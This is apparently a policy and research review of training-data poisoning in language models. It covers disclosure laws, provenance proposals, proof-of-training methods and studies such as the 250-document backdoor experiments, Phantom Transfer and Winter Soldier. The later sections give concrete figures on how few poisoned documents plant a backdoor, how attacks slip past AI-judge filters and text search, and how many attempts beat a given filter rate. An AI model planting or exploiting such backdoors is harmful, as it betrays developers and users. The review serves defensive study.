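China comes closest to requiring developers to inspect their data. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, companies that offer services to the public must use data and models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take steps to make the data more accurate. A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, turned these duties into numerical tests, and a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation,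 but companies need a security assessment to register many public services.

Under the 2024 document, a developer assesses a source before collecting from it and rejects the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Such content includes calls to overthrow the state as well as violence and pornography. The developer repeats the check after collection. Human reviewers then examine at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, and 96% must pass. Keyword filters and classifiers test a further sample of at least 10%, and 98% of that sample must pass. The developer must also keep licences, contracts or collection records for its sources.

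These tests measure how common banned content is, and a backdoor needs very little. Suppose a corpus of ten million documents contains 250 poisoned ones. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 includes even one of them is about 10%:

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

A reviewer who found a poisoned document might still pass it, because it need not break any content rule. Even if it broke one, the corpus could pass with up to 160 failures in the sample. The source check has the same weakness, since a site with 10,000 pages could contain 400 banned ones and stay under the 5% limit. But the collection records could help a developer find a poisoned source later.

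### US defence law and the UK code

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Defense Department to write a cybersecurity policy for its AI systems and a security framework for companies that supply them. The framework must address supply-chain risks, including data poisoning. The act affects suppliers mainly through the department's rules and contracts, and developers who don't sell to the military have no duty under it.

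The UK's voluntary code of January 2025 contains the most useful instruction on web data of any document here. It calls for developers to record at least the source of public training data, such as the address of each scraped page, and the date they obtained it, on the grounds that they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. The European standards body ETSI has based its standard EN 304 223 on the code. The standard is also voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it.

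### The argument over disclosure

Shen and colleagues at Stanford argue that laws requiring disclosure often fail in three ways. The first, which they call a specification gap, occurs when the required information is too general for the law's purpose. Someone who reads that a corpus contains personal data still can't tell whether it contains theirs. To find out, they need what the researchers call membership access, the ability to ask whether a particular document is in the corpus.

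Weak enforcement is the second gap. AB 2013 sets no standard format and names no responsible agency, and private parties can sue only if a failure to disclose cost them money. Developers who disclose candidly may also face copyright claims that cost far more than $2,500. Outsiders can't easily check a summary by prompting the model, because a model may never reproduce a text it was trained on.

The third is an impact gap, where accurate information changes nothing. Consumers may not understand a long list of sources, or may have no alternative if every good model was trained on similar data.

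Throughout, the paper compares AI disclosure with food labels, which advocates of disclosure often cite as a model. In 1994, US regulators found that 48% of the products in random samples misstated their vitamin A and C content, and they later stopped random sampling. When a new law required labels to declare sesame, some companies added sesame to their products because declaring it was safer than risking an undeclared trace. These examples show that disclosure laws can fail, but a regulator would have far fewer large AI models to check than the hundreds of thousands of products that carry food labels.

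Defenders of disclosure see it as a first step. Supporters of AB 2013 in the California legislature argued that people can't make informed choices about AI products without knowing what data went into them, and called the requirements modest. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know what data lay behind systems that might be used to judge their performance. Journalists and researchers can also read disclosures that consumers won't, as in the count of missing EU summaries. Shen and colleagues agree that such intermediaries are important, and favour disclosure with a clear purpose, a common format and an agency able to enforce it.

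Thiel could find abuse images through LAION-5B because LAION had published the web address of every image in the dataset, and LAION then repaired the dataset. A summary saying that the dataset contained images from Common Crawl would not have been enough to find them.

The aims that Shen and colleagues examine don't include countering poisoning, but the first gap they identify applies to it too. Someone who learns of a poisoned website needs to know which models trained on its pages. Outsiders can search Olmo 3's published data, but for closed models they would need membership access (a way to check whether specific data was used in training), which Shen and colleagues say no current policy requires.

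## Proposals for provenance requirements on frontier training runs

The disclosure laws now in force let developers describe their training data in broad terms. Several proposals go further for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists checking training data for security vulnerabilities among the tasks that governance should encourage. Other proposals are much more detailed. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want to stop attackers from tampering with models, as does the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, are more concerned with keeping dangerous abilities, such as bioweapon design, out of models altogether.

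### Records and protected filters

Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers keep training data on write-once drives, where saved files can't be changed. More than one person would have to approve any change to a dataset. Developers would also store copies at distant sites and hash them again from time to time, so that a clean copy could replace a damaged one.

Developers would log every filter and transformation they apply. They would also record a stable address and collection time for each web page, and which model generated each piece of synthetic text. Olmo 3's developers already keep much of this information for web pages. Knowing which model generated the synthetic text would help developers guard against subliminal learning.

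The proposal also covers the filters, which few other documents discuss. An insider who can't alter the corpus could swap a filter for a less accurate one, or corrupt the examples that train it, so that poisoned documents from outside get through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping the filters' workings secret, requiring joint approval for updates, and planting known malicious samples to see whether the filters still catch them. A missed sample would be a good warning that somebody had changed the filter, although a clever saboteur might change it without affecting its performance on the known samples.

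Separate teams could build separate filters, for example one for spam and another for hidden messages, to limit what any one insider knows. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this would slow the work, might produce worse filters, and would concentrate power in the few people who understood the whole pipeline.

These measures would go into voluntary standards from NIST, which government agencies could use when buying AI systems. The standards would have three levels, each meant to withstand a different kind of attacker.

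| Level | Typical attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states | About 1,000 | Close to $1 billion |

The security level (SL) scale is better suited to rating defenses against break-ins than against web poisoning. Anyone who can afford a few lapsed domains could use them to plant poisoned data before the corpus is collected, and an SL5 storage system would then protect that data along with the rest.

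### Government-led poisoning exercises

Both think tanks take their model from Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and infrastructure. The weaknesses it exposed led to the creation of the body that became US Cyber Command.

Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies try to break into developers' data stores, while private security firms try to poison models on isolated copies of the training systems. The firms would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose advantages each round, which would show how much protection is enough. One or two companies would volunteer at first, but by the third year participation could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts.

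It is unclear how to run a poisoning exercise with text planted on the web. The poison has to survive every later stage of training, and if it does, the developer may have to restart an expensive run. A small test system avoids that risk but may not be realistic. Poisoning exercises would therefore probably reveal more about the risks from insiders and purchased data than about those from web crawls.

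IFP proposes a $250 million pilot under a new AI Security Office, which the Commerce and Defense departments would lead jointly. Attacking teams would test for "sleeper agents", IFP's term for models with backdoors, by examining laboratories' data curation and later training. Defending teams would assess the available tools. The plan doesn't specify which records developers must keep, so laboratories would mainly have to provide access. If the pilot succeeded, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions.

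IFP justifies a central programme by arguing that skilled staff are too scarce for every laboratory to build its own tools, and that non-profits have too little money. It also says there are no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating the attack. This is nearly true of text poisoned before collection, but overstated for stored datasets, which hashes and signatures protect.

### Reporting, customer checks and canary tokens

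Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring developers above some size threshold, and the vendors who supply them, to disclose their training datasets to a government auditor through a secure platform. Reports would cover sources, composition, filtering methods and significant changes. Disclosure to an auditor would be far more useful in a poisoning investigation than the EU's public summary. If someone discovered a poisoned website, the auditor could search for its pages in the training data of closed models without publishing anything.

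Vendors would also have to verify the identity of customers who buy large or sensitive datasets, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These checks might expose a group secretly buying data for a dangerous model. They would do little about poisoning, because there the buyer needs to know about the vendor and its workers.

Canary tokens are unique strings that publishers would place in documents containing hazardous information. A regulator would tell developers which strings to look for, and developers would have to exclude any document containing one from their training data. An attacker has no reason to label a poisoned page this way. A vandal who found a token could also paste it into good pages to get them excluded.

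Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce canary tokens first, then reporting and customer checks. Mandatory filtering and data security would follow only if necessary. Someone worried mainly about poisoning would want nearly the opposite order.

### Proving which data produced a model

An auditor who receives a dataset still needs to verify that the developer trained on it. The usual first step is for the developer to commit to the dataset before training by publishing the root of a Merkle tree built from it, with random numbers mixed in to keep the contents secret.

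A dishonest developer could still commit to a clean dataset and train on another. To rule this out, the developer has to connect the dataset to the finished weights. Let θᵢ be the weights before step i, sᵢ the training algorithm's other working numbers, and dᵢ the data for that step. Each step applies the same update rule f:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

If every step follows this rule and every dᵢ comes from the committed dataset, nothing else has influenced the model since training began. Repeating the whole run checks this directly but roughly doubles the compute required. The methods below try to check it with less compute.

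#### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced the idea of a "proof of training data" in 2023, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of saved checkpoints. A model briefly overfits to the data it was just trained on and predicts that data unusually well, so the verifier checks for this effect. If a checkpoint doesn't show it for the data the developer claims to have just used, the claim is probably false. The paper's main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

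The check is fairly fast, but the verifier has to see the data, so keeping it secret depends on trusting the verifier. The check is also much better at detecting missing data than extra data. A model trained on everything declared, plus some secret poisoned documents, will still show the expected effect of the declared data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method could not reliably detect such additions, which are the main concern with poisoning.

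#### ZKPROV

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, use zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In their example, a hospital signs a description of a patient dataset that includes a root for its contents. A company fine-tunes a model on the dataset and wants to prove this without revealing the records or the weights. For each layer j of the model, it takes the change in the weights, ΔWⱼ, and computes:

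Bⱼ = ⟨ΔWⱼ, vⱼ⟩

The brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The list vⱼ comes from random values tied to the signed description. The proof shows that the hospital's signature is genuine, that ΔWⱼ is the difference between the old and new weights, and that the company calculated Bⱼ correctly.

However, the calculation doesn't repeat any of the training. A company could fine-tune the model on different data and still compute valid values from the resulting weight changes and the hospital's real signature. Namazi and colleagues claim that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the authorised data, but their formal definition of a forgery covers only descriptions that the hospital never signed. Their scheme also assumes that the hospital is honest.

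They tested it on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which they fine-tuned on 800 biomedical examples. It is unclear how long a proof takes to generate. One set of results gives about 1.5 seconds on a laptop, and another gives 122 seconds. The timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers are also identical to those for one, two and three datasets, which suggests a mistake in at least one of the tables.

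#### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma come closer to checking the training itself. At every step, their software records a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the model before and after the update. It signs each record and links it to the previous one. A random draw that depends on the finished record then determines whether the software checks the step by repeating the update and comparing the results. A cheating trainer therefore has to commit to each step before learning whether it will be checked.

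At every step, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the result, which is much smaller than the full weights and so faster to hash. Changing only a few weights would almost certainly change the hash. A change designed to leave the hash intact has to affect many weights, which makes it easier to catch when the software repeats a step.

The certificate also contains a hash of every short run of consecutive tokens in the corpus. Someone who has found a poisoned web page could use these hashes to check, without seeing the rest of the corpus, whether a model was trained on a passage from that page. This check would not detect a reworded copy of the passage.

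Liu and Sharma tested models with up to 2.02 billion parameters. Recording and checking 1% of the steps increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. If the 19% increase in training time applied to the larger Olmo 3 model, it would add about $520,000 to the estimated $2.75 million training cost. But the measurements covered 100 million tokens on two GPUs, and Olmo 3's main mix is about 59,000 times as large.

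In tests that spread undeclared data evenly through training, the system caught amounts large enough for meaningful poisoning almost every time. An insider could instead put all the undeclared data into a few steps. If k steps contain such data and the software checks each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, assuming a check always detects the data.

| Steps with undeclared data | Chance of detection, 1% checked | Chance of detection, 5% checked |
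|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 25 | 22% | 72% |
| 250 | 92% | Nearly 100% |

A single training step of the smaller Olmo 3 model covers about 4 million tokens, more than enough to fit 250 poisoned documents. Putting them all in one step might weaken the attack, since earlier experiments needed more poisoned samples when each step contained more of them. Still, a developer who fears this kind of insider would be wise to check more than 1% of steps.

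The program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own computer, inside an obfuscated virtual machine. The system's weakest assumption is that the trainer can't copy or alter this virtual machine, since the trainer may be a company or a state with full control of the hardware. The mathematical guarantees rely on a stronger cryptographic method instead of the virtual machine, but that method would be slower. The verifier also needs the model's starting weights, and the certificate doesn't cover any training done before them.

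A zero-knowledge proof of every step would remove the need for random checks, but it is much slower. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 700 times as many parameters and needed about 1.4 million updates. They also cite Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), whose outlined design for frontier models would need dedicated hardware.

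### What developers have said

IFP, a think tank, reports that frontier laboratories acknowledge security concerns but have resisted requirements for stronger security, often because the necessary tools and practices don't exist yet. It says the laboratories have also expressed interest in making models more reliable, as long as this doesn't slow progress. Individual companies' positions may differ from this summary.

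In their technical reports, developers say more about how they select data than about how they protect it. Hausenloy and colleagues note that Meta described the classifiers it used to filter Llama 3's data, but that developers generally use language models as filters to improve performance, not safety. Reflection AI has made one of the more specific public statements about integrity, in describing how it freezes the training sequence and checks its links to source documents.

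Companies have also agreed to share some information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Banerjee and Aarne take this as a sign that the companies see the need to coordinate, but warn that existing exemptions from competition law may not cover details of poisoning attacks. They want the government to join the exchange and protect it legally. If one developer found a poisoned website, others could search their own data for it.

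### Objections and replies

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures would slow developers down, and that storing the model's full state at every training step would probably take too much space. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the weights alone come to about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving them at each of 1.4 million steps would take nearly 20 petabytes, roughly 800 times the size of the main training mix. A 32-byte hash for each step would take only 45 megabytes. Detailed records of the data are therefore practical, and most of the storage would go to recording the model as well. Hausenloy and colleagues would spare smaller companies by applying the reporting rules only above a spending threshold.

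**Secrecy.** Developers treat their data mixes as trade secrets, and a government store of many companies' datasets would be an attractive target for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that strict security could protect the reports. Commitments reduce the risk further, because an auditor could hold the roots and request particular documents only when there was a reason to. The conflict between secrecy and openness is harder to resolve for filters. Publishing them lets outsiders find weaknesses, as Graf and colleagues did with Dolma 3, but it also lets attackers test their text in advance.

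Two honest training runs can end with different weights, so an auditor who repeats a run and gets a different result can't tell whether anyone cheated. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into repeatable training. Liu and Sharma partly avoid the problem by repeating single steps on the original system, so small differences don't have time to build up. They also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint beyond rounding error, and the system detected every attempt they plotted.

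People can easily copy a dataset or have a model generate a new one in private. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this could undermine their proposals and say international coordination would be necessary. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that frontier-scale training is easier to police than data, because the computing it requires is detectable. A regulator could then ask for records whenever a developer starts a sufficiently large run, wherever the data came from.

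All three proof methods would accept a poisoned document if the developer had declared it, because the record would be accurate. Reading the declared data may not reveal the poisoning either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge fails to filter out the poisoned samples even when given an exact description of the attack. They also describe backdoors that a model learns by generalising from data that contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

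Under these proposals, developers would combine provenance records with tests of the finished model and monitoring during use, on the assumption that some poisoned data will get through. The records would then help investigators work out which change or source let it in.

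## The 250-document experiments and the limits of provenance

Several of the cases above relied on the finding that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. The number comes from experiments that Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. An attacker who needs a fixed share has to plant more documents in a larger corpus, but if a fixed number is enough, the size of the corpus gives no protection and a defender has to stop nearly every planted document.

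### What the experiments found

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest models therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

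Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A poisoned model should produce normal text until the trigger appears, and then gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text in their training data.

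The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two other tests. One taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The other fine-tuned chat models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues state two main limits. They didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text did gradually weaken the language-switching backdoor. They also tested only a few simple behaviours, and a more complex one might require more documents. Olmo 3's main mix is about 23 times as large as the biggest training set in the study, so applying the result to current models means assuming the pattern continues.

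### Later estimates of the number

Two studies of fine-tuning also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they disagree about how many are needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50, for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in a model that uses software tools. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. *SilentCall* counted an attempt as successful only if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time, which may explain part of the gap.

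*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes closest to testing what Souly and colleagues left out. It planted a backdoor that triggers a harmful action instead of gibberish, then trained the models further on clean data. After that training, the backdoor never worked in any of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, it worked on at most 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 tries at each. With 50,000, the result ranged from 0.6% to 20.8% across three model sizes, so the number of documents didn't predict success well there. Each of these settings had only one run.

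It is therefore better to treat 250 documents as a cautious planning figure for simple backdoors than as a constant. An attacker who wants a finished assistant to take a particular action may need many times more.

The share of poisoned text does matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on randomly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly:

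Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Adding clean text lowers ε, which reduces the damage. This is probably the better comparison for Poison Fountain's unrelated errors.

### How many attempts a defence requires

Graf and colleagues estimate the number of attempts an attacker needs by dividing the number of documents wanted by the chance that each one gets in. If controls stop a fraction t of planted documents, that chance is 1 − t, so an attacker who wants 250 needs:

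250 / (1 − t)

The last column of the table adds the assumption that one attempt in 10,000 leads somebody to discover the whole campaign.

| Share of planted documents stopped | Attempts needed | Chance that nobody discovers the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 98% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 78% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | Almost zero |

These figures are averages, so an attacker who made 25,000 attempts against a 99% rejection rate would get fewer than 250 documents through about half the time. A 97% chance of reaching 250 would take roughly 28,300 attempts.

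If attempts are anonymous and cost almost nothing, even a filter that blocks 99.9% of them is a weak defence, because a program can post 250,000 comments. The defence is stronger when attempts are expensive. If each one required a paid contractor's account and $20 of work, 25,000 attempts would cost $500,000. Traceability adds to the effect, as the last column shows. A filter that forces the attacker to make more attempts also gives website owners and developers more chances to notice the attack.

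The defender's task looks harder if the attacker's resources are fixed. If an attacker can plant a million documents, controls would have to stop 99.99% of them to leave only 100, which was too few for the attack to succeed in the original experiments.

#### Why stricter filters run into false alarms

A developer can stop more planted documents by making a filter stricter, but the filter will also remove more good ones. If it can't distinguish planted pages from ordinary ones, stopping 99% of the planted pages means discarding about 99% of the ordinary pages. For Olmo 3, that would reduce the web text in the main mix from 4.51 trillion tokens to about 45 billion. Existing filters come close to this worst case for planted comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the rates at which pages with planted comments and pages with original comments passed Dolma 3's filters.

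A filter designed to find poison can do better. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors that each caught every example of a simple planted backdoor. One compared word frequencies and wrongly flagged 3.6% of clean data, and the other used an AI judge and wrongly flagged 7.8%. At those rates, they would flag about 113 million and 246 million clean documents, respectively, among the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix. The rates on web pages could be quite different, because the tests used short instructions and answers.

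Developers already discard most of the web, so deleting 4–8% of a corpus may be acceptable, depending on which documents they lose. If the false alarms are mainly technical documentation or text in a language with little text online, the model could become noticeably worse in those areas.

#### When attempts succeed or fail together

The formula assumes that each document has an independent chance. Checks on whole websites don't work that way. Suppose a developer's checks wrongly accept 1% of hostile sites, and an attacker has 25,000 pages. If all the pages are on one site, there is a 99% chance that none get in and a 1% chance that they all do. If the attacker instead puts 250 pages on each of 100 unconnected sites, the chance that at least one site gets through is:

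1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

One accepted site would then supply all 250 documents. With a cap of 100 pages per domain, the attacker would need at least three accepted sites, and the chance would fall to about 8%. If the developer could link the sites through ownership records or copied text, it could reject all of them at once.

Combined filters give less protection than their individual rates suggest if they miss the same documents. Two independent filters that each stop 90% of poisoned documents would together stop 99%, but two that make identical mistakes would still stop only 90%. An attacker who can run public filters can discard the documents they catch before publishing anything, so those filters may add little to the number of documents the attacker has to publish.

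### Poison that escapes data checks

Phantom Transfer is strong evidence against relying on inspecting the data. It builds on subliminal learning, which generally required both models to come from the same base. Phantom Transfer, however, worked between models from different companies.

In one experiment, the researchers told Google's Gemma 3 to favour the United Kingdom while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They removed every answer that obviously referred to Britain or that an AI judge said showed any positive sentiment towards it, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then named the UK when asked for a favourite.

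| Treatment of the data before fine-tuning | Answers naming the UK |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 50% |
| Filtering by a judge with a full description of the attack | 56% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 44% |

Even with the full description, the judge flagged only 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences, and none consistently stopped the attack. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison came closest, blocking one of the four preferences tested, but a real defender wouldn't have those samples.

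A vendor or insider who supplies a whole fine-tuning set could more plausibly carry out the attack as tested than a stranger who can plant only a few web pages. The attack worked during fine-tuning, usually on datasets that were entirely poisoned, and its success depended on the poisoned share. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human readers would notice a pattern.

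Poisoned data can also escape inspection if it leaves out the target behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training corpus. They used a separate model to compose poisoned texts that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They intended the method to help dataset owners test whether somebody had trained a model on their data.

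An investigator who knew both the prompt and the response couldn't find these documents by searching for either one, so such an attack would defeat tools like OLMoTrace, which look for matching text. Ordinary filtering would catch the current version, because the poisoned texts were jumbles of unrelated words and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. The method also required knowing the target model's architecture and tokeniser. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that later versions might be harder to spot.

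### The pull towards looser filtering

Developers may also have commercial reasons to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw Common Crawl text with the output of five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text if they trained on it for long enough.

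The main comparison used a sample of 670 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues repeated part of it with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl. They predict that raw text would begin to outperform text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules at about 10³⁰ calculations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Filtering will therefore probably remain worthwhile for some years, although developers may gradually loosen it as they run short of new text.

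Looser filtering would make planting text easier. In the Dolma 3 estimate, an attacker would have to try about 187,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the corpus, but only about 10,000 without the rule-based, language and quality filters.

Mohri and colleagues tested random strings and pages with shuffled words, not deliberate poisoning. Large models tolerated this noise well, but the team expects that enough repetitions of a false statement would still teach a model the falsehood. In a small check of four school and university subjects, pages supporting a correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. That ratio is reassuring about accidental errors, but a backdoor uses a trigger that never appears in legitimate pages, so those pages can't contradict it.

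A developer could drop quality filters and keep checks on sources, since the two serve different purposes. Excluding a few thousand suspicious domains would discard far less text than a filter that removes 87% of the crawl.

### What provenance can still achieve

Provenance gives a defender information that the text doesn't contain. A planted page may read just like a legitimate one, but its domain may have changed owners a week before the crawl, or its text may have appeared on 40 new sites on the same day. A filter that uses such facts can remove more poisoned pages without discarding an equal share of good ones. This information is least useful for an old, reputable site that accepts anonymous comments.

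For some kinds of tampering, the number of altered documents doesn't matter. If a developer trains only on files that match a trusted hash, an intruder who alters stored files will fail whether they change 250 documents or 250 million.

Records also help after an attack has succeeded. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model. A developer who has kept the corpus and its lineage records can apply detection methods that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the documents.

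Provenance records matter most for poison that nobody can recognise by reading. If a vendor's dataset turned out to contain Phantom Transfer examples, the developer could remove everything from that vendor and repeat the fine-tuning without having to identify the poisoned examples. The same records would let an investigator find a Winter Soldier attack by its source when a search for its wording found nothing. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model.

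Their audits show why the last part isn't enough on its own. Asking a model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### A corpus built from known sources

The most drastic response to poisoned web pages is to stop using most of the web. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what developers would give up. It contains about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code.

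At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, a third of Olmo 3's main mix and an eighth of FineWeb. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter Comma models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar compute. A restricted corpus can therefore produce a competent small model. But those Llama models date from 2023, and the comparison doesn't show whether 2 trillion tokens would be enough for a frontier model.

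Kandpal and colleagues vetted their sources for licensing, but some of that work overlaps with vetting for security. To avoid "license laundering", in which someone republishes a protected work under a false licence, they accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They excluded several large collections for this reason, and also left out text written by AI models. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for open licences, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those whose entire content was openly licensed.

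Many of the remaining sources still accept text from strangers. The Common Pile includes wikis, questions and answers from StackExchange, public chat logs, and comments from GitHub. An attacker could plant a document in any of these under a valid licence.

A version built for security would probably keep court decisions and books printed before 1929, whose authors could not have been trying to influence a language model. The developer would still have to trust whoever scanned and hosted them. This version would also drop or closely screen the forums and wikis, which Kandpal and colleagues included partly because conversations help a model learn to answer questions. Their experiments don't measure how much dropping or screening these sources would reduce the model's performance.
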